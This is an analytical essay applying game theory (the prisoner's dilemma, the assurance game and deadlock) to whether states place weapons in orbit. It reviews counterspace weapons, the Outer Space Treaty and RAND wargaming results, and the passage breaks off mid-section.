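# The prisoner's dilemma in military space competition, and why states may put weapons in orbit without announcing it

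## What counts as a weapon in orbit, and what does the law forbid?

Military space competition is the rivalry among states to support their armed forces with satellites and to be able to deny rivals the same support. The United States, China and Russia lead it, and ten other states have or are developing ways to attack satellites or their radio links. A 1967 treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but leaves most other weapons there legal, so whether a state deploys them depends largely on what it expects its rivals to do.

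Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In one of its models, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two sides does better by arming, whatever the other does, yet both would rather that neither armed than that both did. States that rely on satellites may be in that position, and they may also have reasons to arm without announcing it. To assess either idea, readers need to know what satellites do for armed forces and what a state may lawfully send into orbit to attack them.

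### Satellites and the forces that depend on them

Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, below about 2,000 kilometres. Cameras capture more detail from there, and the large constellations that supply internet access use it too, according to *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security*, a glossary from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Navigation satellites orbit at around 20,000 kilometres. Many communications and weather satellites use geostationary orbit, a ring 35,786 kilometres above the equator where a satellite circles at the same rate as the Earth turns and so stays above one spot. ATC Network's *Nearly 17,000 active satellites now orbit the Earth* gives the total for 2026. Of these, 11,041 belong to Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX, and 1,434 are Chinese, according to Unmanned Airspace.

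Armed forces use satellites to communicate with distant units, guide ships and missiles, find targets and detect missile launches. According to a retired Chinese general quoted in Khalid's *Strategic Vulnerabilities in Space* (2025), China lost track of some missiles it fired during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, and its military blamed an alleged disruption of GPS, the American navigation system it relied on. China then built its own system, BeiDou. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 510 Chinese satellites able to gather intelligence, which make it easier for China to find American aircraft carriers. CGSR (2025), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, still judges the United States more dependent on satellites than China, though China's growing use of space also gives the United States something to attack. An army that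 relies more on satellites has more to lose from a fight in orbit, which gives its rivals more to gain from being ready for one.

Satellites are also hard to protect. In the commonly used circular orbits they move at three to eight kilometres per second, compared with about 0.75 for a bullet, according to War on the Rocks. Their speed gives them little protection, because their paths follow from physics and anyone who has tracked a satellite can predict where it will be. The Aerospace Corporation (2020) treats this predictability as a basic fact of any conflict in space. A satellite can dodge, but *Maneuvering in Space* explains that shifting the orbit of an object moving that fast may need a large change of velocity. That takes a lot of propellant, all of which has to be carried up on the original launch. Satellites can also be hit by debris, and the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) estimates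 that over 1.2 million fragments larger than a centimetre are in orbit, each big enough to cause catastrophic damage.

### Militarisation and weaponisation

The militarisation of space is the use of satellites to support armed forces, as when American early-warning satellites watched for missile launches during the Gulf War. This practice is nearly as old as spaceflight. Weaponisation goes further, by placing devices in orbit that are meant to damage, disable or interfere with targets in space or on Earth.

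UNIDIR reports that many people apply "weaponisation" to ground-based missiles aimed at satellites as well as to weapons in orbit, that some languages have no separate word for it, and that some states doubt anyone can define a space weapon. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about restraint, because "keep weapons out of orbit" and "build nothing that could hit a satellite" are different promises. The second had little force almost from the start, since the United States held its first anti-satellite test in 1959 and the Soviet Union followed in 1963. The first looked intact for much longer. In 2025 Khalid wrote that tests so far did not amount to a continued presence of weapons in orbit, but that judgement needs revisiting because the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it has some there.

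### The kinds of counterspace weapon

A counterspace weapon is any means of disrupting or destroying space systems, including their ground stations and radio links. An anti-satellite weapon, or ASAT, attacks the satellite itself. These weapons differ in where they are based and whether their effects are permanent.

| Weapon | How it works | Where it sits | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent ASAT | A missile climbs from Earth and strikes the satellite as it passes | Ground, ship or aircraft | No |
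| Co-orbital ASAT | A satellite manoeuvres close to its target, then rams it, explodes nearby, grips it or interferes with it | Orbit, where it may lie dormant for some time | Rarely after a physical attack; usually if it only jams |
| Jamming and spoofing | Radio noise drowns a signal, or a false signal takes its place | Mostly the ground; possibly orbit | Generally yes |
| Laser or microwave | A beam dazzles sensors or burns out components | Ground, aircraft or orbit | Depends on the power and the target |
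| Cyber | An intruder gets into a control network, a ground station or users' modems | Any computer with a way in | Usually, unless the intruder wrecks the satellite through its own controls |
| Nuclear | Radiation and an electromagnetic pulse damage electronics over a wide area | A missile, or a satellite carrying a warhead | No |
| Space-based interceptor | A satellite rams a missile in flight, and may be able to ram other satellites | Orbit | No |

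Destroying a satellite creates debris that endangers everyone in orbit, including the attacker. When Russia hit one of its own dead satellites with a missile in November 2021, the U.S. Space Force counted 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, which endangered all astronauts then in low orbit, including Russia's. Anti-satellite tests by four countries have left 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to the *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) from the Secure World Foundation, a private American body that tracks such weapons from open sources. A missile strike is also relatively easy to trace to the attacker, whereas jamming leaves no wreckage and is, according to UNIDIR, hard to attribute.

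Lasers are hard to classify because, as the Aerospace Corporation notes, an attacker can tune a beam for temporary disruption or permanent damage. Russia began giving its Peresvet lasers to missile divisions in 2018. In a fact sheet, the U.S. Space Force says it believes these lasers can hide missile movements by blinding satellites overhead. It also describes a Russian project for a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon and could threaten every satellite. This is a rival's account of a secret programme, so it deserves some caution, but such a weapon would endanger everyone else's satellites as well as the enemy's.

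Space-based interceptors also belong on the list, though less obviously, because their stated purpose is to stop missiles. They are the most contested part of Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, describe them as satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while their rocket motors are still burning. A device that can do that might well be able to hit a satellite, which follows a predictable path. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, expects other states to see the interceptors as a possible anti-satellite weapon whatever the United States intends, and thinks the programme gives China and Russia a reason to build their own.

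The Secure World Foundation's 2026 report, which covers events through February of that year, finds 13 countries developing counterspace capabilities: the United States, Russia, China, India, Australia, France, Germany, Iran, Israel, Japan, North Korea, South Korea and the United Kingdom. At a CSIS event, transcribed as *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), the report's co-editor Victoria Samson said that nearly all 13 have some electronic warfare capability, while the more escalatory weapons belong mostly to the four that have carried out destructive tests (the United States, Russia, China and India). She called the ratings "kind of a gut check", which is reasonable given how much is secret.

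In wars, states have used only the non-destructive kinds. Samson and Brett (2026), in *The Counterspace Surge*, count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia–Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025. They also describe how Iran spoofed Starlink terminals during protests in January 2026 and briefly cut its population off the internet. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) quotes the foundation's finding that China probably has substantial jamming capabilities, but that there is no public evidence it has used them in military operations.

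France, Germany, India and Japan are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites, small craft that would shadow a valuable satellite and fend off attackers. India's interest followed an incident in 2024 in which a neighbour's satellite reportedly came within a kilometre of one of its own, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*. Any country with a bodyguard satellite will have a co-orbital counterspace capability, Samson says in a Breaking Defense report. A craft that can drive off an intruder can presumably also approach a satellite that poses no threat.

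### One satellite, two descriptions

China launched Shijian-21 in October 2021. *Dual-Use Shijian Satellite Program Ramps up in 2025* (Hope, 2025) reproduces the one-line description from the state news agency Xinhua, which said the satellite was mainly for testing ways of reducing space debris. In late December, Shijian-21 approached a dead BeiDou navigation satellite that had been drifting around the geostationary belt since 2010, matched its orbit and later docked with it. On 22 January 2022, Shijian-21 fired its engine and towed the dead satellite to about 3,000 kilometres above the belt, far beyond the usual disposal orbit at about 300 kilometres. It released the satellite four days later and then returned to geostationary orbit. SpaceNews reconstructed these movements from commercial and American military tracking data because Shijian-21's makers had released no details about its purpose.

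Shijian-21 did something useful by clearing a hazard from a crowded and valuable orbit. But a satellite that can seize a dead satellite and drag it away might be able to do the same to a live one, and the U.S. Space Force lists Shijian-21 among systems that "could also function as weapons". Samson told SpaceNews that one could read the episode either way. China has shown the same suspicion of an American company's servicing vehicle, the MEV-1, which it grouped with two plainly military American systems in a submission to the United Nations on threats in space. Brian Weeden, then at the Secure World Foundation, thought this unhelpful because China wanted to service satellites itself without others judging that a threat.

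This is the problem of dual use, where one object has both a peaceful and a military use. UNIDIR notes that some specialists prefer to call an object like Shijian-21 "dual-purpose", because it has a benign job but could be used to do harm. They reserve "dual-use" for systems like GPS that serve soldiers and civilians at the same time. The distinction is sensible, but not everyone uses it.

No definition of "space weapon" has won general acceptance. Some states have proposed counting any object in space that was produced or converted to damage or disrupt other objects. Critics answer that this leaves out missiles on the ground, and that for some satellites only the owner's intent separates a tool from a weapon. A definition based on capability would cover every servicing satellite. If the definition depended on purpose instead, it would cover only satellites whose owners admitted they were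 meant as weapons. Under either definition, a state would struggle to make a credible promise to keep weapons out of orbit.

### What the Outer Space Treaty says

The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October, remains the main law on weapons in space. Its limits on them are narrower than people often suppose, and are mostly in Article IV. The article's first paragraph bars the parties from putting into Earth orbit any object carrying "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" (United Nations, 2002), installing such weapons on celestial bodies, or stationing them elsewhere in space. The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon on them.

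Article IV forbids a state from testing a rifle on the Moon but not from testing a conventional anti-satellite weapon a few hundred kilometres above the ground, because its second paragraph does not mention Earth orbit. Nor does it ban jammers, lasers, satellites built to ram other satellites or non-nuclear interceptors in Earth orbit. The nuclear rule bans placing weapons in orbit, so a state could design a nuclear anti-satellite weapon on the ground without breaking Article IV, but would break it by launching one into orbit with its warhead aboard.

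The law also limits how a state may use a conventional weapon in orbit. Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires the parties to act in accordance with international law, including the United Nations Charter, and Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force. The Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* concludes that having a conventional weapon in orbit is lawful, but using it may not be. The Charter does not define force, so it is less clear which uses are prohibited. Smashing another country's satellite would surely count as force, but jamming it for a few minutes might not.

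Article IX adds a duty to consult other states before any activity that might cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful use of space. UNIDIR observes that no state has ever used the procedure. Raju finds no explicit obligation to notify anyone of close approaches of the kind that worried India, or to keep any particular distance.

Under Article XVI, a state can withdraw from the treaty by giving written notice to the depositary governments, which are the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union). It does not have to give a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect one year after they receive the notice.

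The treaty also has "no measures for compliance", according to the Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty*, and so no system for checking that states keep it. Article XII opens stations and vehicles to visits by other parties, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. For objects in Earth orbit, Article X only requires states to consider requests to observe the flight of what they launch, and Article XI asks them to share information about their activities as far as is "feasible and practicable". Under the later Registration Convention, states report each satellite's basic orbit and "general function" to the United Nations. "Debris mitigation" would be a true description of Shijian-21's function, but other states still wouldn't know what else the satellite might do.

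## Is the competition to arm in space really a prisoner's dilemma?

The Outer Space Treaty does not ban most conventional weapons in orbit, so a state that keeps its weapons on the ground presumably thinks restraint serves its interests. The prisoner's dilemma offers one explanation of why states might arm anyway and all end up less safe, but it applies only if governments rank the possible outcomes in a particular order. The evidence on orbital weapons fits another model, the assurance game, at least as well, and the United States, China and Russia may not all rank the outcomes the same way.

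### Two states, two choices

Imagine two rival states that both rely on satellites. Each can either keep weapons out of orbit (restrain) or place them there (deploy). Each chooses without knowing what the other will do, and no higher authority can hold either to a promise.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a state is to deploy alone, because in a war it could disable the other state's satellites without facing orbital weapons itself. The second best is for both to refrain. The third is for both to deploy, which leaves both having paid for weapons and with their satellites at risk. The worst is to refrain while the other deploys. The table assigns illustrative numbers to these outcomes, with the first state's payoff listed first in each pair.

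| | Second state restrains | Second state deploys |
|---|---|---|
| First state restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First state deploys | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the four payoffs T, for the temptation to deploy alone (5); R, for the reward of mutual restraint (3); P, for the punishment of mutual deployment (1); and S, for the "sucker's payoff" of restraining alone (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same result.

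If the second state shows restraint, the first gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by deploying. If the second state deploys, the first gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by deploying. Deploying is therefore a dominant strategy, one that does better whatever the other side does. The second state faces the same payoffs, so it also deploys, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Neither can do better by disarming alone, because a state that gave up its weapons while the other kept them would fall from 1 to 0.

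More trust would not make restraint the better choice. Let p be the probability that the other state restrains. Restraining is worth 3p on average, and deploying is worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Deploying is therefore worth 1 + p more, which is positive for every p and largest when p is 1. A state gains most by deploying when it is certain that its rival will not. Promises alone cannot change this incentive, though the prospect of later rounds might.

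Kirby (1988), in *SDI and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied this model to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, parts of which would have been in orbit. Kirby, a US Air Force colonel, began with nuclear arsenals. He gave a superpower a payoff of 2 for being the only one with nuclear weapons, 1 if neither had them, −1 if both did and −2 for being the only one without. He argued that missile defence had the same structure. Neither side would accept being the only one undefended, so both would build defences, even though these would be leaky and expensive and the transition to them might be dangerous.

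Kirby's own account of one-sided deployment fits the prisoner's dilemma badly. He wrote that if only the United States were building a shield, the Soviet Union might be tempted to launch a nuclear strike before the shield was ready, and he thought this could be the most dangerous of the four outcomes. But a shield that provokes a nuclear attack can hardly be worth more to its owner than mutual restraint, as the dilemma requires (T > R). The problem is easy to miss because he gave no numbers for missile defence. Neither superpower built a comprehensive missile defence before the Soviet Union dissolved, although the technical difficulty may explain that just as well as a preference for restraint.

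### The same choices with different payoffs

Suppose each state would rather share an unarmed orbit than be the only one with weapons there, perhaps because it expects its rival to catch up soon or its allies to object. Let mutual restraint now be worth 4, deploying alone 3, mutual deployment 2 and restraining alone 0. This is an assurance game. Each state does best by matching the other, since restraining is better if the other restrains (4 against 3) and deploying is better if the other deploys (2 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual deployment are therefore both stable.

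The better choice now depends on p, the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and deploying is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will deploy, even though mutual restraint is its favourite outcome.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who work together to trap a stag will all eat well, but if one of them runs after a hare, the stag escapes. Jervis used the story in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to argue that even states content with the world as it is can fail to cooperate, because no authority can make and enforce laws between them and cooperating can end in disaster if the others don't.

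The threshold of 2/3 depends on how bad it is to be caught unarmed. If a state had enough spare satellites to raise the payoff of restraining alone from 0 to 1, restraining would be worth 1 + 3p, and the threshold would fall to 1/2. Spare satellites could therefore make restraint easier even if relations between the two states did not improve.

In a third ordering, called deadlock, a state prefers mutual deployment to mutual restraint. For example, the two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma could be swapped, so that mutual deployment is worth 3 and mutual restraint is worth 1. A treaty that kept weapons out of orbit would make two such states worse off, so they have nothing to negotiate, and even one such state is enough to prevent an agreement.

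| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy alone | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Both deploy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Restrain alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reply if the other restrains | Deploy | Restrain | Deploy |
| Best reply if the other deploys | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
| What could produce restraint | Different payoffs, or repeated play | Good evidence that the other will restrain | A change in what the states want |

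Two states that both arm could be in any of these games, so an arms race alone isn't enough to tell which one they are playing. It depends on what each state prefers. If each prefers mutual deployment to mutual restraint, the game is deadlock. If each prefers mutual restraint, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if being the only armed state would be better still. It is an assurance game if being the only armed state would be worse than mutual restraint.

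### Destructive tests and the cost of giving them up

In an essay published by CSIS, a Washington research centre, five American specialists describe the United States, China, India and Russia as "locked" in a prisoner's dilemma over anti-satellite tests (Loverro, Chow and colleagues, 2022, *The ASAT Prisoner's Dilemma*). Each country had used a direct-ascent missile to destroy one of its own satellites: China in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. All four governments had reason to fear the debris and said they wanted some kind of limit, but none would give up its own right to test because none knew or trusted the others' intentions.

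Loverro and colleagues propose that the United States stop such tests on its own, without waiting for a treaty. The ban would deliberately cover only tests in which something hits an object in orbit, so states could still develop anti-satellite missiles, test them with near misses and use them in war. They conclude that the ban would have "nearly zero cost to adopters", pointing out that China had made no debris in its tests since 2007 and that, according to American intelligence, its programme did not seem to have suffered.

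If that is right, the four states were not in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a destructive test brings the tester a military benefit b, and its debris does harm d to every state in orbit, including the tester. With two states, each does better by testing, whatever the other does, if b is greater than d. Both are worse off when both test than when neither does if b is less than 2d. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when b lies between d and 2d, for instance when b is 3 and d is 2. If states lose almost nothing by giving up tests, b is close to zero and below d, so each state does better by not testing, whatever the others do. The essay draws the same conclusion when it says that the United States can pursue its interests "regardless of the actions of other nations".

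One could defend the essay by arguing that governments overestimated b. Some officials may have believed that war in space was coming and that a tested missile would frighten rivals, in which case the payoffs as they saw them formed a prisoner's dilemma. Loverro and colleagues acknowledge that motive but put more weight on mistrust. Yet mistrust prevents cooperation in an assurance game, whereas a state in a prisoner's dilemma would test even if it trusted its rivals completely.

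States' later behavior suggests that the essay was right about the harm from debris but wrong to describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. China had already stopped creating debris without a promise from any other country, and the United States declared its own moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests in April 2022.

States give up little under the ban because they keep their weapons, whereas a state that promised to keep weapons out of orbit would have to give up those weapons. That promise would also be harder to check. Many countries can detect a cloud of debris, so Loverro and colleagues think the ban needs no verification system, but nobody can confirm from the ground that a satellite like Shijian-21 will only ever tow dead satellites.

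### Do the rivals want an unarmed orbit?

Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, makes the case for deadlock in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, though without using the word. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it. He thinks it is wishful thinking to assume, as Americans do, that everyone values stability and that patient negotiation will find an arrangement that suits all sides. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily sign an arms treaty with Britain, for example, but has no use for one.

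Trachtenberg's main historical example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would then see less need for large offensive forces. According to Trachtenberg, the Soviet Union's greatest build-up of missiles able to strike American forces came after the treaty.

His essay is about arms control in general, mostly nuclear, so it can't settle what China and Russia want in orbit. A state that wants to overturn the international order might still prefer an orbit without weapons if it expected to lose an arms race there. For example, by Trachtenberg's account, Moscow signed the 1972 treaty to hold back American technology in areas where the Soviet Union was behind. Even that selfish motive made a mutual limit on defences better for Moscow than open competition.

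The diplomatic record also fits his argument poorly. China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States rejected in 2008. Fabian, in *Psychology of Deterrence in Sino-U.S. Space Relations*, expects Washington to avoid limits on its anti-satellite weapons because they might be useful in a war with China. Koplow, in *Deterrence as the MacGuffin*, collects American statements on space arms control, including a diplomat's claim that there was "no, repeat no, problem in outer space for arms control to solve". Going by such statements alone, the United States looks more like the state in deadlock.

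Public proposals are weak evidence of what a government prefers, however, because a state can safely propose a ban that it expects its rival to refuse. The draft treaty dealt with weapons placed in space, so it would have ruled out American interceptors in orbit while letting China keep its ground-based missiles. Officials in Washington doubted that China and Russia were serious about it.

Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks that all three states have good but different reasons to accept limits. The United States gets more from satellites than anyone else and should want them to be safe. China and Russia should want to restrain American weapons programmes that might overwhelm them. This is more convincing than a claim that the three share a vision of peaceful space. Each state only has to prefer mutual restraint to mutual deployment, for whatever reason. Koplow also argued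 that limits would be relatively easy to agree because no state had yet built a large arsenal of anti-satellite weapons. That argument is weaker now that the United States has acknowledged having weapons in orbit.

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, give another reason to think that mutual deployment would be worse for everyone. They warn that large anti-satellite arsenals "may make war in space appear inevitable" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Norms plus counterspace weapons RAND recommends holistic strategy to deter space attack*, 2023). They also think that rivals could mistake some defensive measures for preparations to attack.

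This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened. Whitman Cobb's *A Commercial Space Security Dilemma* (2023) explains why it might be severe in space. Sensors can show precisely where a satellite is and what it is doing, but they are poor at showing why. A satellite that moves towards another might be spying, preparing to jam it or avoiding debris. Townsend's *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020) finds many traits of a security dilemma in orbit and warns of an arms race that could lead to war.

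States can fall into a security dilemma even when none of them wants to attack. Fabian uses prospect theory, a psychological account of risk, to describe how this could happen to the United States. According to the theory, people take fewer risks when they are satisfied with their position and more when they feel they have lost something. Applying this to states, he expects China, which remembers a century of humiliation by foreign powers, to take more risks than the United States. But American strategists remember Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 2001, and a government commission warned in 2001 of a "Space Pearl Harbor". Fabian thinks such memories lead them to overestimate the chance of a surprise attack and to buy weapons as insurance.

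In the assurance game, restraint is riskier than deployment. A state that restrains itself gets 4 if its rival does the same and 0 if its rival deploys, while a state that deploys gets 3 or 2 respectively. A cautious state would want to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint before it restrained itself, and a state that expected a surprise attack would put that probability well below two-thirds. The United States could therefore arm in orbit and reject treaties even if it would prefer that nobody had weapons there.

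### When one side depends more on satellites

So far both states have had the same payoffs, but the real rivals do not depend on satellites equally. Koplow argues that if the United States and an opponent took turns destroying each other's satellites, the United States would be worse off even with better weapons, because it would run out of targets long before its opponent did. The debris would also hurt the United States more, because it uses space the most. He concludes that threatening to retaliate in kind deters less in space than elsewhere, and that retaliating against launch sites on the ground could turn a bloodless attack into a wider war.

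Unequal dependence on satellites can prevent restraint even if only one side is tempted to deploy alone. Suppose the heavier user has the assurance payoffs (4 for mutual restraint, 3 for deploying alone, 2 for mutual deployment and 0 for restraining alone), because it benefits greatly from its own satellites and would gain little by attacking the few its rival has. Suppose the lighter user has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma (3, 5, 1 and 0 for the same outcomes), because disabling the other side's satellites would help it greatly in a war. The lighter user will deploy whatever the heavier user does. The heavier user can predict this, so it deploys too. They end up with 2 and 1 when they could have had 4 and 3. Reassuring the heavier user about its rival's intentions would not help, because the rival really does intend to deploy.

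American analysts often see China as less reliant on satellites than the United States. A RAND report summarised in OODA Loop's *National security space based capabilities and U.S. deterrence* says that China "may be motivated to exploit any evident U.S. vulnerabilities" in space. But China's reliance on satellites is growing, which might make China less tempted to deploy weapons in orbit and Washington more tempted.

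Dependence on satellites also varies with where a war takes place. Goirigolzarri (2019), in *A Need for Speed*, notes that a state fighting close to home can use local substitutes for satellites, while the United States, fighting far away, would need satellites more. In a conflict over Taiwan, the United States would therefore depend on satellites more than China would, even if both had the same number.

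### More than two states

Any agreement would have to account for at least the four states that have destroyed satellites in tests. Cooperation in an assurance game is harder with more players. Suppose a state has three rivals and would regret restraining if even one of them deployed. If each rival restrains with probability p, independently of the others, all three restrain with probability p³, which reaches 2/3 only when p is about 0.87. A state that was 80% sure of each rival's restraint would therefore restrain if it had one rival but deploy if it had three.

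Destructive testing is also a prisoner's dilemma over a wider range of benefits when there are four states instead of two. Each state still gains from its own test if b is greater than d, but if all four test, each bears the debris of four tests. They are then all worse off than if none had tested whenever b is below 4d, whereas for two states the threshold is 2d. If b were 3d, for example, two states would both gain from testing, but four would all lose.

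These calculations treat the states as separate players, which may exaggerate the problem. Trachtenberg describes unprecedentedly broad cooperation between China and Russia, including joint work on space technology and early warning of missile attack. If they act as a bloc, the two-state game fairly approximates their rivalry with the United States. Koplow is encouraged that fewer states have seriously explored attacking satellites than the nine that have nuclear weapons, because negotiations generally get harder as more states join. But the number of states interested in such weapons has grown since he wrote that several years ago.

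Private companies also make the competition harder to model as a game between two states. Some strategists, including Townsend, have suggested that armed forces could reassure their rivals by buying services from private firms, since a commercial satellite looks less hostile than a military one. Whitman Cobb disagrees. A rival has to consider what a government could do with a satellite, whoever owns it, and the US government is the most important customer of many American space companies. Starlink may carry civilian and military messages at the same time, and other states cannot easily tell when soldiers are using it. She expects China and the United States to build up their own space industries in response to each other, much as they would in an arms race. A two-state model could account for the companies only by treating them as part of the state.

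### What models of war in orbit show

Most formal models of conflict in space start after the decision to arm. *Adversarial Pursuits in Cislunar Space* (2025) works out how one spacecraft should chase another between the Earth and the Moon. *Orbital Escalation* (2026) models an attacker who takes control of a satellite and demands a ransom. In one scenario, a well-prepared defender restores the satellite three times and loses about $9 million, while the attacker loses $14 million and collects nothing.

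*Gaming Space* (Morgan, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) presents a RAND method for helping the US Air Force decide which satellite defences to build. The attacker picks a weapon, the defender picks a counter and the attacker looks for a way round it. Analysts score each option on how well it works, whether it will be available in time, how much it risks escalation and how much political damage it would do. The method assumes the adversary has weapons, so it can't be used to judge whether both sides would have been better off without any. It does show that a weapon can work well and still be a poor choice, which a payoff table can hide by reducing each outcome to a single number.

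Another RAND model, Gaming Investments in Space Technology (GIST), more closely represents the choice between restraint and deployment. In it, two states prepare over 10 to 30 years, during which a war breaks out on Earth. They can invest in weapons or in resilience, such as spare satellites, and they decide whether, when and what to attack in orbit. Bonnie Triezenberg first used GIST in a dissertation on deterring war in space.

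Goirigolzarri used it to test whether slow procurement puts the United States at a disadvantage. He ran 64 scenarios, each at three speeds of American procurement. The scenarios varied which side began with weapons, which began with resilience, how much each depended on satellites, and whether the players followed standard rational choice or prospect theory. Procurement speed mattered little, but the starting conditions mattered a great deal.

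In all 16 scenarios where neither side began with weapons, neither built any and the war stayed out of orbit. Where only one side began with weapons, it achieved what Goirigolzarri calls "complete supremacy". Where both were armed, nearly all the scenarios led to fighting in orbit unless both also had resilience. He reports that mutual resilience prevented fighting in orbit in all 16 scenarios where both sides had it. That is not quite consistent with his claim that being the only armed side always led to supremacy, because only one side began with weapons in eight of those 16 scenarios.

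These results support two parts of the prisoner's dilemma ranking. Being the only unarmed side was disastrous, and an orbit where both sides had weapons was usually worse than one where neither did. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two unarmed states would both deploy weapons, and in GIST they never did. An unarmed orbit was stable, as in an assurance game. This held even when one side depended more on satellites than the other. However, Goirigolzarri excluded wars near a rival's territory, where the United States would depend on satellites far more than the rival, because such extreme inequality masked the effects he wanted to study.

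Later work with the RAND model gives less reason for confidence in resilience. Triezenberg, Langeland and Downing (2022) found in *Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict* that better defences against physical attack did not change an adversary's strategy. When attacking satellites served its long-term interest, the adversary switched to another weapon or target. In some games the attacks began two or more years before the war on the ground. Triezenberg and her co-authors had used artificial intelligence to make the model more realistic, and they acknowledge that the model's complexity made it hard to tell which conditions produced which kind of conflict.

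Two of Goirigolzarri's assumptions favour restraint. In the scenarios based on prospect theory, both sides begin content with their position in the world, which excludes the resentful powers that Trachtenberg and Fabian describe. All the scenarios also assume perfect information, so neither side could start building a weapon in secret. Over 10 to 30 years, the fear of an open response might restrain even states that would deploy in a single round, so the model can't show whether the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Goirigolzarri doubted that real states could stay unarmed. They can adapt missiles to hit satellites, they would struggle to check the purpose of a satellite in orbit, and the first to arm would have a great deal to gain.

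## Why does mutual restraint break down even when both sides prefer it?

Rival states choose between restraint and deployment year after year, so a state that arms in orbit has to consider how its rivals will respond. Fear of that response can keep weapons out of orbit even when the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. But this fear deters only if rivals are likely to notice a deployment, can answer it fairly soon and rarely mistake harmless behaviour for arming. None of these conditions is assured in space, and the American plan for interceptors in orbit makes restraint even harder to sustain.

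### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) repeatedly, perhaps once a year, with no known last round. Both start with restraint. If either discovers that the other has put a weapon in orbit, both deploy permanently from the next round on. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. The threat is credible because, once one state has armed for good, the other does better by arming too (a payoff of 1 instead of 0).

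The discount factor, δ, is how much the next period counts relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A government that expects war or an election soon may have a lower δ, because it may never collect later rewards. Lasting restraint is worth R + δR + δ²R + ... = R/(1 − δ), which is 30 when R is 3 and δ is 0.9.

Now suppose one state deploys in secret. It gets T in each period until its rival discovers the weapon, which happens with detection probability q per period. After that, both get P for good, which is worth P/(1 − δ). If V is the value of cheating, then

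V = T + δ[qP/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V]

The cheat gets T now. By the next period, its rival has either found the weapon (probability q) or missed it (probability 1 − q), in which case the cheat is back where it started. Solving for V gives

V = [T + δqP/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − q)]

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when R/(1 − δ) ≥ V. Multiplying out the fractions turns this into

R(1 − δ) + δqR ≥ T(1 − δ) + δqP

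and collecting the terms in q gives the condition for restraint:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)]

With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, q must be at least 0.11 to deter cheating. At that rate a rival needs nine periods on average to discover the weapon, so even rather poor surveillance can be enough. If deploying alone is worth 9 instead of 5, q must be at least 0.33. Impatience also raises the requirement. With the original payoffs and δ = 0.7, q must be at least 0.43, and if δ is below 0.5, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating.

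The derivation assumes that the payoffs stay the same and that neither state knows when the rivalry will end. If they knew which round was last, both would deploy in it, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning would rule out restraint in every earlier round. The derivation also makes three assumptions that are doubtful in orbit: that the rival responds in the next period, that it never detects a weapon that isn't there, and that a state that cheats can't use its head start to win outright.

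In an assurance game, T is smaller than R, so the condition holds even if q is zero. Neither state would gain by cheating, even if it were sure of getting away with it. Restraint fails only when one state doubts that the other will hold back, which can happen even if neither has cheated.

### Striking first, answering late and breaking out

A state with the only weapons in orbit gains most if it can disable its rival's satellites at the start of a war. A bigger first-strike advantage therefore raises T, the payoff for arming alone. A decisive first strike would also weaken the threat of retaliation in a way the formula leaves out, because a state that has lost its satellites and the means to replace them may be unable to retaliate in orbit.

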